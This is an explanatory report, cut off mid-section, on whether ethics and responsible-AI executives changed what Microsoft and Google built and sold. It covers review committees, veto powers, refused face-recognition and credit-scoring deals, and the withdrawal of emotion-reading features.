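# What Ethics Executives at Technology Companies Have Changed

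## What ethics executives do and how to judge their effect

An ethics executive is a senior employee whose main job is to keep a company's products from doing harm. Large technology companies began to appoint them around 2017. Microsoft, Google, IBM, Salesforce, Twitter, Meta and OpenAI have had executives or teams doing this work. The industry calls this work "responsible AI" when it concerns the fairness, safety, privacy and social effects of AI products, and "trust and safety" when it concerns the rules on what users may do with a product. It is hard to establish whether these people changed what their companies built and sold, because titles are a poor guide to an executive's power and a product can change for several reasons at once.

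### The titles and where they came from

The titles overlap. A chief ethics officer usually has the widest brief, including legal uses of technology that the company might still want to avoid. A chief responsible AI officer deals with AI products and the checks they go through before release. Trindel, who holds this post at the software company Workday, describes it in *The Rise of the C‑Suite Role AI-First Companies Can’t Ignore* as building systems that perform well and deserve people's trust. A head of trust and safety runs the staff who write and enforce the rules for users. A chief privacy and trust officer comes to AI from data protection, the older field of handling personal information lawfully.

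Many companies avoid the word "ethics". In *The rise (or not) of AI ethics officers*, a 2025 Computer Weekly feature, Brandon Purcell of the research firm Forrester attributed this to multinationals having to deal with cultures that have different norms. A chief AI officer has a different job, despite the similar title. A March 2026 guidebook from Japan AISI, the Japanese government's AI safety institute, makes that officer responsible for both getting the most corporate value out of AI and securing trust in it, so the same person promotes the technology and answers for its risks.

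Microsoft took up AI ethics early. According to Davenport's *What does an AI ethicist do?*, its chief executive began speaking publicly about AI ethics in 2016, and two senior colleagues formed an internal committee on it in 2017. In May 2018 Tim O'Brien, a general manager with a background in marketing and communications, took a full-time post in AI policy and ethics. O'Brien had asked for the job and described it as "advocacy and evangelism". The duties Davenport lists are speeches, customer meetings, coordination inside the company and research on how attitudes to privacy differ between countries, and they do not include power over launches.

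Salesforce, which sells software for managing customers, then hired Paula Goldman as its first chief ethical and humane use officer, starting in January 2019. Pulse's *Salesforce is hiring its first Chief Ethical and Humane Use officer* reported that the announcement came during a year of protests by tech workers against deals with the US military and immigration authorities. MediaPost's *Salesforce Hires Paula Goldman As Chief Ethical Officer* mentioned criticism of Salesforce's own contract with the US border agency. Scandals elsewhere in the industry added to the pressure. Stanford HAI's *Inescapable Logics and Unresolvable Tensions* (2020), an article on interviews with people two researchers called "ethics owners", opens with Google's abandoned plan for a censored Chinese search engine and with Cambridge Analytica, the 2018 scandal over the use of personal data.

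So companies created at least some of these posts in response to protest and bad press. That makes the executives' effect harder to judge, because the same pressure can change a product without their help. The role has spread slowly outside the large technology vendors. Computer Weekly found in 2025 that it had not taken off, four years after the World Economic Forum called for chief AI ethics officers.

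### From advice to veto

An ethics executive's authority over a product can take four forms:

- **Advice.** The executive gives a view and the product team does as it likes.
- **Escalation.** The executive can take a disagreement to a superior, who may order the product team to comply.
- **Sign-off.** The launch waits until the executive has certified the product against requirements that the company set beforehand. The executive sees every product, but one that meets the written requirements gets its signature whatever the reviewer privately thinks of it.
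- **Veto.** The executive can stop a launch or sale on his or her own judgement, unless someone more senior overrules it.

Some companies give an internal review committee the power to approve, restrict or refuse a proposed product, feature or sale.

In the little survey evidence available, few organisations report giving their AI governance role a veto. Frimpong and Botchey (2026), in *Where Are the AI Governance Roles?*, surveyed 351 organisations across many industries, and 285 answered a question about the role's authority. Of those, 58 (about 20%) said the role could approve or veto AI systems, 113 described an influential adviser, 56 a role limited to documentation and compliance, and 39 a merely symbolic role; 19 were not sure. The survey can't establish how common vetoes are at companies like Google, because participants were recruited through targeted invitations that recipients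 could pass on, only 26 of the 351 organisations work in telecommunications or technology, and each answer is a senior manager's opinion of their own employer. Still, it is striking that 208 of the 285 managers described an adviser or a weaker role, since an outsider might assume the role could block a system.

*Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*, a 2025 review of 12 AI developers' safety policies, found that most of the policies defined risk ownership poorly. Anthropic has a Responsible Scaling Officer, but its policy did not specify whether that officer owns all AI risks or only advises on them. G42, an AI company in Abu Dhabi, was the only one with a dedicated management-level risk committee, which includes its chief responsible AI officer.

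People in the field disagree about whether a veto is desirable. Ryan Mangan, who founded the technology firm EfficientEther, told Computer Weekly that without a place among the top executives and "real veto power" the title risks being a "mid-tier badge". Frank Buytendijk of Gartner, another research firm, prefers an advisory board, because he thinks project managers who fear losing control of a project will not bring their dilemmas forward. He had asked such boards how often companies fail to follow their recommendations, and reported that this "essentially never happens". This is weak evidence of the boards' influence, because they were describing themselves, and companies would also follow the recommendations of a board that proposed only what managers would accept. His concern about candour is more persuasive, because a committee cannot reject a project over a problem that managers have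 kept from it.

### Budget, reporting line and dismissal

What any of these powers is worth in practice depends on money, on managers and on job security.

Budget matters at every level because reviews require staff. An adviser without staff sees the design late, when only easy fixes are still possible. An executive who escalates a concern needs staff to run tests and produce results to show the superior. Sign-off and veto powers require the most staff because products have to wait for the reviewers. An understaffed office either approves products without examining them or builds up a backlog, and managers ask permission to skip review.

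The reporting line is the chain of managers above a role, and it determines who sets the role's budget, judges its work and can remove its holder. For an adviser, it largely determines who listens. It is especially important for escalation, because a complaint achieves little if the superior who hears it also promised the launch date. Stanford HAI describes ethics teams asking for a delay to make a fix and managers refusing. For sign-off and veto, the reporting line determines who can overrule a refusal and how easily. Among the 282 organisations that answered Frimpong and Botchey's question on reporting, 27 placed the role under the chief executive and 29 under the board, while 79 respondents did not know. A reporting line can also change while the title stays the same. Goldman started under Salesforce's chief equality officer, and by February 2026 Salesforce's *Paula Goldman, EVP, Chief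 Ethical and Humane Use Officer* also listed her as an executive vice president of product. That presumably brings her closer to launch decisions and to the people whose launches her office examines.

Protection from dismissal makes the other powers usable. An unprotected employee who gives frank written advice, or complains over a manager's head, can lose a promotion or a job. If the head of a product division can dismiss the executive who withholds a signature or vetoes a launch, the executive may lose the job after the first refusal. In *Who Can Say No?*, a paper on control inside AI companies, Rosenbacke, Rosenbacke and colleagues (2026) therefore want challenges to come from someone whose pay and promotion do not depend on the decision going through.

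European law requires such conditions for two related posts, though these rules do not cover ethics executives who hold neither. *Position of the data protection officer* (2016), an article of the General Data Protection Regulation, requires organisations to give that officer the necessary resources and a direct line to the highest level of management, and forbids them to dismiss or penalise the officer for doing the job. The Digital Services Act, the EU's law on online platforms, requires the head of compliance at the largest platforms to report directly to the management body, and forbids the company to remove that person without the body's approval (text reproduced in Prighter's *Due Diligence obligations for a transparent and safe online environment*).

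### Decoupling and ethics washing

A company can set all of this up without changing what it does. Decoupling is a gap between an organisation's formal policies and its practice. In *Institutionalized Organizations* (1977), Meyer and Rowan described decoupling and argued that organisations gain legitimacy by adopting the structures society expects of them, and rely on good faith instead of inspection. Ethics washing is ethics work done for appearance. Biddle, Nelson and Olugbade define it in *How Can We Know if You are Serious?* (2025) as signalling a commitment to ethics without acting sufficiently in accord with it.

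Neither term implies that the staff are insincere. In *From Ethics Washing to Ethics Bashing*, Bietti (2020) uses "ethics bashing" for the opposite mistake of dismissing ethics itself because companies have abused the word.

### Four questions for every case

Biddle and colleagues treat power as the ability to get others to do something they would not otherwise have done. By that standard an ethics executive's effect is the difference between what the company did and what it would have done without the executive. Four questions help to find it:

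1. What did the company decide, and how did the product differ afterwards?
2. Who made the decision?
3. Would it have happened anyway because of law, press coverage, staff protest or cost?
4. Did it last?

Under the first question, principles, training courses and new hires count only if they led to something a user or customer could notice, such as a missing feature, a later launch or a refused sale. A power to refuse counts for little by itself. Rosenbacke and colleagues call a stop authority that nobody has used or tested "a claim, not a fact". They also warn against treating the number of stops as a score, because frequent stops may come from vigilant reviewers or from weak control earlier on. They would most like to see the number of decisions that changed after a challenge, before anyone needed to stop anything.

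Knowing who made a decision helps distinguish an ethics team's influence from its authority. If a chief executive cancels a product on the team's advice, the team had influence, which it may lose when the next chief executive arrives. It also matters whether a change lasted, since a company can pause a product until reporters lose interest, or keep a review rule but waive it under deadline pressure. Biddle and colleagues describe an ethics office that has real power in most cases but whose company regularly lets urgent products skip review, which they would still call ethics washing.

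The hardest of the four questions to answer is whether the change would have happened anyway, and an invented case shows why. A photo-sharing company has a feature that guesses users' moods from their selfies. In January its ethics team advises ending the feature because it misreads older people, and asks the company to delete the stored guesses. In March the finance director orders every product group to cut its computing costs, and the mood feature is expensive and little used. A law banning such guesses in the company's largest market is due to take effect on 1 September, and the company does not want to maintain two versions. In June the head of product cancels the feature everywhere. In a blog post, the company credits the responsible AI review.

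The company would probably have cancelled the feature even without the ethics team's memo, because of the cost cut or the law. It would probably also have done so without the cost cut, or without the law, because the other two causes would have remained. The test therefore gives credit to none of the three, although something plainly caused the cancellation. Giving full credit to all three would count one cancellation three times.

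Each part of the outcome can be judged separately. The June date is earlier than the law required, which suggests the law was not the only cause, though companies do sometimes comply early. If the company kept other costly features, the memo may have made this one easier to choose for cutting. Deleting the stored guesses would be the strongest evidence of the ethics team's influence, because in this story the law didn't require it and the finance director didn't ask for it. If the company deleted them, the team very likely changed something. If it kept them, and brought the feature back outside the regulated market once its finances improved, the team got too much credit in the blog post.

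### Limits of the evidence

Real cases seldom come with this much detail. Most vetoes are known only from the companies' own accounts. Companies choose which refused sales to describe, and they often leave out the customer's name and the deal's value, so an outsider can't tell whether a company gave up significant revenue or refused a deal that its sales staff had already given up on.

Outsiders see little evidence of rejected products. When a committee stops a feature at the design stage, the feature has no users or release notes, and nobody outside the company can compare the product before and after. An ethics office that does its best work early may therefore appear inactive.

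Departures of ethics staff are much easier to see than the product changes they influenced. When a company dismisses a team, the event has a date and the former members may talk to reporters. When a product manager quietly drops a setting after talking with an ethicist, reporters are unlikely to hear about it. Press coverage will therefore tend to understate the effect of ethics staff, while company accounts will tend to overstate it, and there is no reason to expect the two errors to cancel out. Former employees often know what happened, but they also have a side, so their accounts should appear alongside the company's reply.

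Biddle and colleagues argue that a company which advertises its ethics office takes on a duty to answer detailed questions about it, and that failing to answer is a reason, though not a conclusive one, to suspect ethics washing. This seems fair for questions about structure, such as whom the executive reports to or whether the committee has ever refused anything. It is harsher for questions about individual refusals, which the company may be unable to answer without breaching a duty of confidence to the customer.

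Rosenbacke and colleagues propose that companies keep a record of each consequential decision and publish a summary. The record would include who supplied the evidence, who objected beforehand, who decided, whether anyone could still reverse the decision, and what happened afterwards. Such records could remove much of the doubt about what ethics executives have changed. Without them, the best evidence is a change that outsiders can check in the product, backed by a dated document or a witness with nothing to gain.

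## Microsoft: a permanent review office and a disbanded ethics team

Microsoft has had two ethics groups with different powers. The Office of Responsible AI, created in 2019, writes the company's rules for AI and reviews risky products. It can hold up a product or a sale. The ethics and society team, which could only advise, worked alongside product designers until Microsoft laid off its last members in March 2023.

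### The office and its chief

The office grew out of a committee called Aether, short for "AI and ethics in engineering and research". Eric Horvitz, a senior Microsoft scientist, founded it in 2016 with Brad Smith, the company's president, according to *Aether Committee*, a page on Horvitz's website. Davenport puts the founding in 2017. That year, one of Aether's working groups drew up criteria for deciding which AI applications needed special review before release, and the committee began the reviews. In 2019 Aether helped to set up the Office of Responsible AI, which took over the reviews. Natasha Crampton, formerly Aether's chief counsel, leads the office as chief responsible AI officer.

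Aether continued to advise on new technology. It studied GitHub Copilot, which writes computer code, before its release. According to slides by Horvitz, the study led to more than 30 requests and to new safety features.

It is less clear who Crampton reports to. Microsoft's *Responsible AI*, an article about the company's internal AI projects, says the office reports "into the Microsoft Board of Directors". But in 2025 GeekWire reported a reorganisation that put the office in a new Trusted Technology Group under Teresa Hutson, a corporate vice president with a background in legal work and corporate responsibility. GeekWire did not say whether Crampton answers to Hutson directly. Microsoft's *Responsible AI Transparency Report* (2026) describes a looser link to the board, in which responsible AI leaders "regularly engage" with one of its committees. Most likely, the office briefs the board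 and takes its budget and orders from Hutson's group. Either way, Crampton does not seem to work for anyone who runs a product division.

The Responsible AI Council sits above the office and is led jointly by Smith and Kevin Scott, the chief technology officer. Its members are corporate vice presidents from engineering, sales and the business functions, and it holds quarterly oversight meetings. In product and sales teams, employees called "Responsible AI Champs" spot problems and explain the rules to their colleagues.

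### Written rules and individual judgements

The rules are in the Responsible AI Standard. Around the start of 2021, Crampton wrote for Microsoft that ten engineering groups and two customer-facing teams had tried out a first version from 2019, and that some of them had struggled with how open-ended it was and wanted concrete requirements. The second version (Microsoft, 2022) breaks each broad principle into goals and each goal into steps that a team must take. The goals under accountability, for example, include human oversight and an impact assessment, in which the team sets out early in the design who could be harmed and how.

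The Standard covers ordinary products. For riskier ones, Microsoft's *G7 Hiroshima AI Process (HAIP) Transparency Report* (2025) defines restricted uses and sensitive uses. A restricted use is subject to limits the office has already set for everybody. For instance, Microsoft cannot deploy another company's AI application for a use in a restricted category. For a sensitive use, the team must notify the office, and reviewers judge the case on its facts. A third label, "unsupported use", covers uses that a system was not designed or tested for, or that Microsoft recommends customers avoid.

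A use is sensitive if it meets any of three criteria, which have changed little since 2017:

- It could have a serious effect on someone's legal status or life opportunities, as with software that decides who gets health care first.
- It could cause significant physical or psychological injury.
- It could restrict human rights, as cameras in public places might restrict the right to assemble.

### How a case reaches the president

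Microsoft's *Put responsible AI frameworks in action*, a training unit for outside organisations, describes the steps a sensitive case went through when the expert panel still belonged to Aether.

1. An employee, who may be a developer or a salesperson, notices that a project meets one of the criteria and enters it in a central submission tool.
2. The case goes to the local Champ, who gathers the facts with the office and the project team, assesses the likely effects on people, and looks for an earlier ruling on something similar.
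3. If there is no precedent, or the case needs more expertise, the Champ presents it to the Sensitive Uses panel, a group of specialists from different fields.
4. The panel recommends what to do. It may ask for technical changes, staff training or a narrower project, or it may advise against going ahead.
5. The hardest cases go to the full Aether committee and then to the Senior Leadership Team, which makes the decision.

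Smith belongs to that leadership team, and the panel can also consult him on a case it is still debating. According to Horvitz's website, the leaders received case summaries and the results of the discussions, often with several options and the trade-offs of each. So the experts often left the leaders to choose among options on the hardest cases.

The panel seems to have a veto in practice, though Microsoft's wording is inconsistent. In the training unit, teams "were advised to not proceed" with some projects, which suggests the panel only advises, but the panel "took separate decisions" on others, which suggests a veto.

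The process is probably weakest at its first step, because it depends on employees reporting deals that they may badly want to close. More than 145,000 employees took a course in 2020 that covered the process. Training helps employees who don't know the rule, but it does much less to get a salesperson with a quarterly target to report a deal.

### Custom Neural Voice

Custom Neural Voice is software that generates speech in a particular person's voice. It could be used to restore speech to people with impairments or to fake a politician's voice. Crampton told Reuters, in a 2021 article that Claims Journal carried, that the Sensitive Uses panel spent more than two years debating the software and consulted Smith.

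The panel approved a full release in February 2021, with conditions. Microsoft verifies that the owner of the voice has consented, and a team that includes trained Champs approves purchases. In its 2022 account, Microsoft also said that it limited which customers could use the service, published a list of acceptable uses, and built in technical checks to help ensure that the speaker takes part in creating the synthetic voice. These checks matter because a consent form is easy to forge. Someone who has only recordings of a politician's old speeches would have much more trouble getting past a check that requires the politician to take part.

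This case is stronger than most because customers could notice the changes. AT&T used the product for a talking Bugs Bunny in a shop, and the insurer Progressive used it for Flo, the character in its advertisements, but neither company could simply buy it. Crampton is the source for the claim that the panel made the decision after hearing from Smith, and that account credits Crampton's own office.

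Microsoft would probably have done part of this without the panel. Any company selling copies of people's voices has a legal and commercial interest in their consent, and Microsoft's lawyers would likely have asked for it. Approval of purchases is less likely to have come from anywhere else, because it slows sales and Microsoft's accounts do not mention a law or press campaign that forced it. The two-year delay is weaker evidence of the panel's influence than it seems, because the engineers may have needed some of that time anyway.

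The restrictions lasted at least until June 2022, when Microsoft announced that it would apply similar ones to face recognition.

### The California police request

In April 2019 Smith told a conference at Stanford that Microsoft had refused to supply face recognition for a California law enforcement agency's cars and body cameras. According to Claims Journal (2019), officers wanted to check the face of everyone they pulled over against a database of suspects. Microsoft concluded that the software, trained mostly on pictures of white men, would lead police to hold innocent women and minorities more often. Smith said the company had also refused to put the technology on cameras across the capital of a country that the nonprofit Freedom House rated "not free", but had agreed to supply it to an American prison. A spokesman would not name the customers Microsoft had turned down.

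Crampton later said the sensitive uses review led to the California refusal, and she dated the resulting red line to "as early as 2018". The Office of Responsible AI did not exist then, so the credit belongs to Aether's panel.

The training unit describes what may be the same case in more detail. A law enforcement agency, which Microsoft does not name, asked for face recognition to check drivers at traffic stops, speed up check-in at prisons, and confirm prisoners' identities as they moved within them. The panel ruled on each use separately. It would not support using the system at traffic stops. It allowed a trial of the prison uses on condition that people kept control of the system, that the customer trained its staff, and that the agency came back to Microsoft before using it for anything else.

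If this is the agency Smith spoke about, the two accounts differ. Smith described a refusal, but according to the training unit, Microsoft explained its concerns and the customer "decided not to pursue that scenario". Drivers were spared the scans in both versions. The difference matters because persuading a customer to drop a request costs a company much less than rejecting one who insists, and in the training unit's version Microsoft would have kept part of the business. The value of the deal isn't public.

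The reviewers deserve credit for this much narrower refusal because they made it before the rest of the industry moved, and while Microsoft was still declining to rule out police sales in general. In June 2020, Smith said the company would not sell face recognition to US police departments until there was a national law grounded in human rights. Vanian (2020) reported in *Microsoft follows IBM and Amazon in barring police from using its facial-recognition* that this came a day after Amazon announced a one-year pause and in the same week that IBM left the market. The country was also in the middle of mass protests over the police killing of George Floyd. Microsoft would very likely have adopted this wider ban without a review process.

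### Withdrawing emotion inference

Azure Face is a service that lets software developers send Microsoft a photograph and get back information about the faces in it. In June 2022 Microsoft announced that it would retire the features that guessed a person's emotional state, along with those that guessed gender, age, smile, hair, facial hair and makeup. New customers lost access to these features on 21 June 2022, and existing customers had until 30 June 2023 to stop using them, according to Microsoft's *Responsible AI investments and safeguards for facial recognition*.

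Microsoft's reasons were partly scientific. Experts do not agree on what an emotion is, and the link between expression and feeling does not hold reliably across regions, groups and situations. The company also worried about privacy and that customers could use the guesses to stereotype people or deny them services.

This is the clearest product change in Microsoft's record, because any developer with an account could see that the feature was gone. It was also narrower than the headlines suggested. Microsoft kept the capability for accessibility products such as its app Seeing AI. Emotional AI Lab's *Statement about Microsoft's new "Responsible AI Standard"* noted that the withdrawal applied only to Azure Face, and that Microsoft had promised only to "carefully analyze" other emotion-reading systems.

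It is less clear who made the decision. Microsoft presented the change as a result of bringing Azure Face into line with the new Standard, and Crampton announced it, but her announcement uses "we" throughout and names no panel or executive. Google had begun holding back emotion-reading features two years before Microsoft did. SiliconANGLE (2022) noted that Amazon and Meta had also scaled back face recognition, and that the campaign group Fight for the Future had recently targeted the video-call company Zoom over plans for "emotion AI".

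A product manager in 2022 could therefore have dropped the feature because it was becoming an embarrassment. But the other attributes Microsoft removed suggest that the Standard was the reason. Campaigners were complaining about emotion detection, and few people were demanding that Microsoft stop detecting beards. A company responding only to bad press would probably have removed only emotion detection, while a team checking each function against a written test of fitness for purpose would be more likely to catch the rest.

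### The ethics and society team

The separate ethics and society team belonged to Microsoft's AI organisation, which builds products. The team was largest in 2020, when it had about 30 people, including engineers, designers and philosophers. It made a role-playing game called Judgment Call to help designers imagine how a product could hurt someone. A former member told Platformer that colleagues would read the principles from the Office of Responsible AI and say, "I don't know how this applies". The former member said the team's job was to show them.

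Platformer's *Microsoft just laid off one of its responsible AI teams* described how the team ended, based on interviews with current and former employees and a leaked recording. In October 2022 a reorganisation cut the team to about seven people and moved most of the others elsewhere in the company. At a meeting afterwards John Montgomery, a corporate vice president of AI, told the team that pressure from Scott and from Satya Nadella, the chief executive, was "very very high" to get OpenAI's newest models to customers quickly. An employee asked Montgomery to reconsider. "I don't think I will," he replied, adding that the team was "evolving" and that more of its work would move into the product teams. On 6 March 2023 the remaining members learned on a video call that Microsoft was eliminating the team, as part of 10,000 job cuts across the company.

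Shortly before this, the team had advised on Bing Image Creator, which uses OpenAI's DALL-E to make pictures from written descriptions. Its testers found that a prompt containing only an artist's name and a medium, such as painting or photography, produced images that were almost impossible to tell from the artist's own work. In a memo, they warned that this could harm artists and Microsoft's brand. They proposed blocking the names of living artists and creating a marketplace to offer an artist's real work to anyone who searched for the name.

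Employees told Platformer that Microsoft did neither and launched the tool in several test countries anyway. Microsoft replied that it had modified the tool before launch to address concerns in the memo, and that the memo had led to further work by its responsible AI staff. Both accounts can be true if Microsoft made some other, smaller change. Based on the available evidence, the team had enough influence to get a response but not either of the remedies it asked for.

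Microsoft responded to the report of the layoff by saying that over six years it had increased the number of people working on responsible AI, both in product teams and in the Office of Responsible AI. It also thanked the ethics and society team for its "trailblazing work". Platformer confirmed that the office was still active and counted three groups still working on responsible AI. Two months later, Microsoft announced that it would hire more responsible AI staff, according to Redmond Channel Partner's *Microsoft Ramping Up Its 'Responsible AI Program'* (2023).

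This is a fair reply to the charge that Microsoft had abandoned ethics work, but it doesn't quite answer the employees' complaint that nobody would now turn the office's rules into design decisions. Montgomery replied that staff inside the product teams would do it. The question of whether such staff can say no to the managers around them came up again at OpenAI.

The reporting lines partly explain why Crampton's office survived and the ethics and society team did not. The team answered to an executive who was under orders to ship and who could disband it when speed became the priority. Crampton's office did not report to such an executive, but it is not fully insulated from the same pressure, because Scott, whom Montgomery named as a source of it, co-leads the Responsible AI Council. In late 2022, an objection to an OpenAI launch, if escalated to the top, could have reached someone who wanted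 the launch.

### What the transparency reports count

Microsoft now publishes a yearly report on this work. In its *2025 Responsible AI Transparency Report*, Microsoft said that its pre-release oversight covered every flagship model it added to the Azure OpenAI Service, which rents OpenAI's models to customers, and every release of Phi, its own family of small models.

According to the 2026 report, the Sensitive Uses team handled more than 450 cases from July 2025 to June 2026, bringing the total since 2019 to more than 1,900. Crampton had reported just over 200 for roughly the first year and a half, so the yearly rate has more than tripled. Nearly 30% of the latest cases were systems Microsoft was building for particular customers, and more than 30% involved AI agents (systems that carry out tasks on their own) or similar products. A separate, lighter process handled nearly 2,500 generative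 AI products and features.

That is almost 50 a week, and Microsoft has automated part of the sorting. Employees answer a few factual questions about their product, and software assigns the requirements that apply. The result depends heavily on the product team's own answers, and Microsoft says it has added quality checks for that reason.

The figures break sensitive cases down by technology and industry. About a fifth of the custom systems, for example, were for health care and life sciences. The figures do not show how many cases the reviewers approved unchanged, altered or turned down. The chapters on how Microsoft develops, releases and uses AI name no product, feature or sale that the company refused. They also give no headcount for the office, so readers cannot tell whether the reviewers have kept up with a caseload that has tripled or now spend a third of the time on each case.

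The report gives a few examples of products that went through review and were released with limits. Copilot Cowork, an agent that sends emails and manages calendars, asks for the user's approval before it sends or changes anything, unless the user's instructions already gave permission. It also refuses requests to evaluate an individual employee's performance. Copilot Health, which answers medical questions, asks follow-up questions when a user leaves out details. It opened in May 2026 only to selected adults in the United States.

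A careful product team might have done most of these things unprompted, since an agent that sends the wrong email to a client is bad for business. The refusal to evaluate employees is more interesting, because some managers would presumably pay for a feature that did this. Microsoft doesn't say whether the reviewers asked for the refusal or the product team had already planned it, which would have been more useful to know than the case totals.

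Microsoft also rewrote the Standard during the year, with contributions from more than 80 employees across over 30 teams. Microsoft's *Responsible AI in 2026* (2026) summarises the new version, which separates core requirements from scenario requirements. Core requirements always apply, while scenario requirements apply only to particular kinds of system, such as agents. This split lets the office add rules for a new technology without reopening the whole document. One new set of rules covers chatbots that hold long personal conversations. It requires product teams to use techniques that prevent human-like behaviour and to set boundaries that help users avoid "emotional entanglement", with stronger safeguards for young people. For the first time, the Standard also covers other companies' AI applications when Microsoft deploys them.

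Microsoft analysed more than 100 enacted and proposed laws in preparing it. This is sensible, but it will make the office's effect harder to separate from the effect of the laws.

### Cutting off an Israeli military unit

Microsoft's best-known refusal of recent years began instead with a news report. On 6 August 2025 the Guardian, with the Israeli-Palestinian magazine +972 and the Hebrew outlet Local Call, reported that Unit 8200, an Israeli military intelligence unit, was using Microsoft's Azure cloud to store recordings of huge numbers of Palestinians' phone calls. Nine days later Microsoft announced a review by an outside law firm. On 25 September Smith told staff, in a message the company published, that Microsoft had found evidence supporting parts of the report. He said it had disabled certain storage and AI services for a unit of Israel's defence ministry because Microsoft's terms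 of service forbid the mass surveillance of civilians. Microsoft's other work for the Israeli military continued.

Press reporting prompted this. In his message, Smith thanked the Guardian and explained that its journalists had sources with information Microsoft could not access because of its privacy commitments to customers. He did not mention the Office of Responsible AI.

The effect of staff protest is harder to judge. Employees in the group No Azure for Apartheid had campaigned against the company's Israeli contracts for well over a year, and Microsoft had dismissed several of them. In May 2025, after some of those protests, the company said its reviews had found no evidence that the Israeli military had used its technology to harm people in Gaza, and it withdrew nothing. The protests had not been enough by themselves, but they probably made the Guardian's later findings harder to ignore.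 Protesters also occupied Smith's office in late August, while the new review was under way.

The episode exposes a gap in the sensitive uses process that better reviewers would not close. Reviewers examine what a customer proposes to do with an AI system before Microsoft builds or sells it. A contract for cloud storage may never meet the criteria for review, because storage is not AI, and Microsoft has promised not to look at what customers store. The reviewers could object to the California agency's plans because the agency had told Microsoft what it wanted face recognition for, but in the Israeli case, by Smith's account, the company needed reporters to tell it what was happening.

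## Google: committees that refused business and what became of them

In October 2020 a committee at Google voted down a lending project in a market the company wanted to enter. By autumn 2021 another committee had blocked 13 features planned for an existing product. These refusals are among the best documented in the industry. Google has since broken up the team that ran its ethics reviews and dropped its public pledges on weapons and surveillance. A forum inside Google DeepMind, the division that builds Google's main AI models, now approves their release.

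### Three committees with different jobs

Google published its AI Principles in 2018, the year of the tech workers' protests. The principles set objectives, such as avoiding unfair bias, and named four kinds of application Google would not pursue. Jen Gennai, who had led user research in the company's trust and safety department, helped write them. According to Google's *Jen Gennai, Director of Responsible Innovation*, she founded the Responsible Innovation team that year to apply the principles, with specialists in ethics, human rights, user research and racial justice.

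Google also began sending new AI services to review committees in 2018, a year after Microsoft did. Three of these committees were operating by 2021, according to the Reuters article in Claims Journal.

Two of the committees belonged to Google Cloud, which rents computing power and software to other companies. Lemonaid, a group of about 20 managers, social scientists and engineers, reviewed deals for custom AI systems that particular customers wanted Google to build. Iced Tea, which drew on the same professions, reviewed general-purpose components that Google Cloud might sell to many customers. Andrew Moore, then head of AI at Google Cloud, thought both names were acronyms, but the full versions had been lost.

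The third committee, the Advanced Technology Review Council, covered the whole company and had more than a dozen top executives and engineers. Its rulings seem to have bound the Cloud committees, since Iced Tea acted on emotion-reading software after the council ruled on it.

Iced Tea had a harder job than Lemonaid, whose reviewers knew who was asking for the technology and why, because a general-purpose component has no single buyer or purpose. Moore gave an example in *At Google Cloud, A.I. ethics requires ‘Iced Tea’ and ‘Lemonaid’* (Kahn, 2022). Google had considered building software to detect whether factory workers were wearing safety equipment. Moore worried that managers could use it to obstruct a union, or that a repressive government could adapt it to track dissidents in public places. Google was wary of building it, though Kahn did not report a final refusal.

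Tracy Pizzo Frey, Google Cloud's managing director for responsible AI, sat on both Cloud committees and was the main source for the lending case. Jascha Galaski of the Civil Liberties Union for Europe, a campaign group, told Reuters that truly independent and transparent company committees were not realistic, and favoured outside oversight.

### The credit-scoring refusal

In September 2020 a financial services company approached Google Cloud about using AI to decide whom to lend to. The company thought AI could assess creditworthiness better than other methods. The project seemed a natural fit for Google, which already sold banks tools for spotting abnormal transactions and had Deutsche Bank and HSBC as clients. Google Cloud expected AI credit scoring to become a market worth billions of dollars a year and wanted to establish itself there.

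After weeks of internal discussion, the Lemonaid committee met in October and voted unanimously against the project. It concluded that the data could lead the system to repeat discriminatory practices from around the world. A credit-scoring system learns from past loans, and past lenders often discriminated. If banks rarely lent in a Black neighbourhood, for example, few people there have a record of repaying a loan, and a system trained on the banks' files may treat an address there as a sign of risk.

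Over the previous year Lemonaid had already rejected three similar proposals, including one from a credit card company and one from a business lender. This time it also adopted a policy that Google Cloud would skip every financial services deal related to creditworthiness until the concerns could be resolved. In the policy, Lemonaid told sales staff that Google still hoped to build credit products someday, once research on unfair bias had advanced enough.

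Google very likely refused the work because of the committee. The business side had a commercial reason to accept it, and Reuters reported no press campaign or staff protest about the client. American law already forbade discrimination in lending, but lenders use statistical credit scores under that law every day, so Google could presumably have sold a lawful system. The European Union did not propose its rules for credit-scoring AI until the following spring.

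The refusal may still have cost Google less than the size of the market suggests. The "billions" were a forecast for the whole industry, and the value of this client's contract isn't public. Pizzo Frey's counterpart in sales had also been eager for a broader ruling, perhaps because sales staff were tired of spending weeks on proposals that Lemonaid then rejected. A clear ban would let them turn to customers they could sign. The general policy may therefore have met less resistance than the first refusal, even though it looks like the bolder decision.

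Moore also described a request from a customer that wanted to monitor calls to its support centres and estimate each caller's stress from breathing rate and tone of voice. Kahn wrote that Google "steered clear" because the software might be biased by race or ethnicity. He gave no date, vote or contract value, so this case is much weaker evidence than the lending one.

### Thirteen blocked emotions

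Since 2015 Google Cloud had offered a service that labeled photographs of people as showing joy, sorrow, anger or surprise. In 2020 the Advanced Technology Review Council held back new services for reading emotion. Gennai told Reuters that one reason was that cultures differ in how they associate facial cues with feelings. Iced Tea blocked 13 labels that developers had planned to add to the existing service, including embarrassment and contentment.

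In 2021 Iced Tea also put the original four labels under review. It was considering a replacement that would describe facial movements, such as a frown or a smile, without interpreting them. People frown at bright sunlight as well as at bad news, so reporting only the frown avoids a guess about its cause.

Someone at Google had planned the 13 labels, so without the council and Iced Tea some of them would probably have reached customers. Google also acted before Microsoft withdrew its own emotion features. But the council's objection applied equally to sorrow and contentment, and Google was still selling the four original labels while Iced Tea reviewed them. Blocking a feature that has no users is much easier than taking one away from paying customers.

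It is unclear whether either restriction is still in force. Lemonaid wrote the lending policy as a temporary one, which Google could lift without telling anyone outside. Google's *AI Principles Progress Update 2023* (2023) lists finance and "affective technology" (systems that detect or respond to emotion) among the areas that got particular attention in reviews of generative AI. Google could have replaced the bans with case-by-case review, or both could remain in place, since finance includes much more than lending and the list applied to generative AI projects across the company.

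### Gebru and Mitchell

Google's most widely reported dispute over AI ethics involved Timnit Gebru and Margaret Mitchell, who had no known role in these committees. They led the Ethical AI research team and could publish a paper warning about a technology, but Gennai's team and the committees handled launch reviews.

The dispute was about such a paper, which Gebru, Mitchell and several colleagues wrote in 2020 on the risks of large language models, the systems that generate text for chatbots. It discussed the models' energy use and cost, the prejudices they pick up, and how they could be used to spread disinformation. Google's managers told Gebru to withdraw the paper or remove the names of Google employees. Jeff Dean, the head of AI research, said that the authors had submitted it without waiting for internal review and that it ignored relevant work on reducing bias and energy use.

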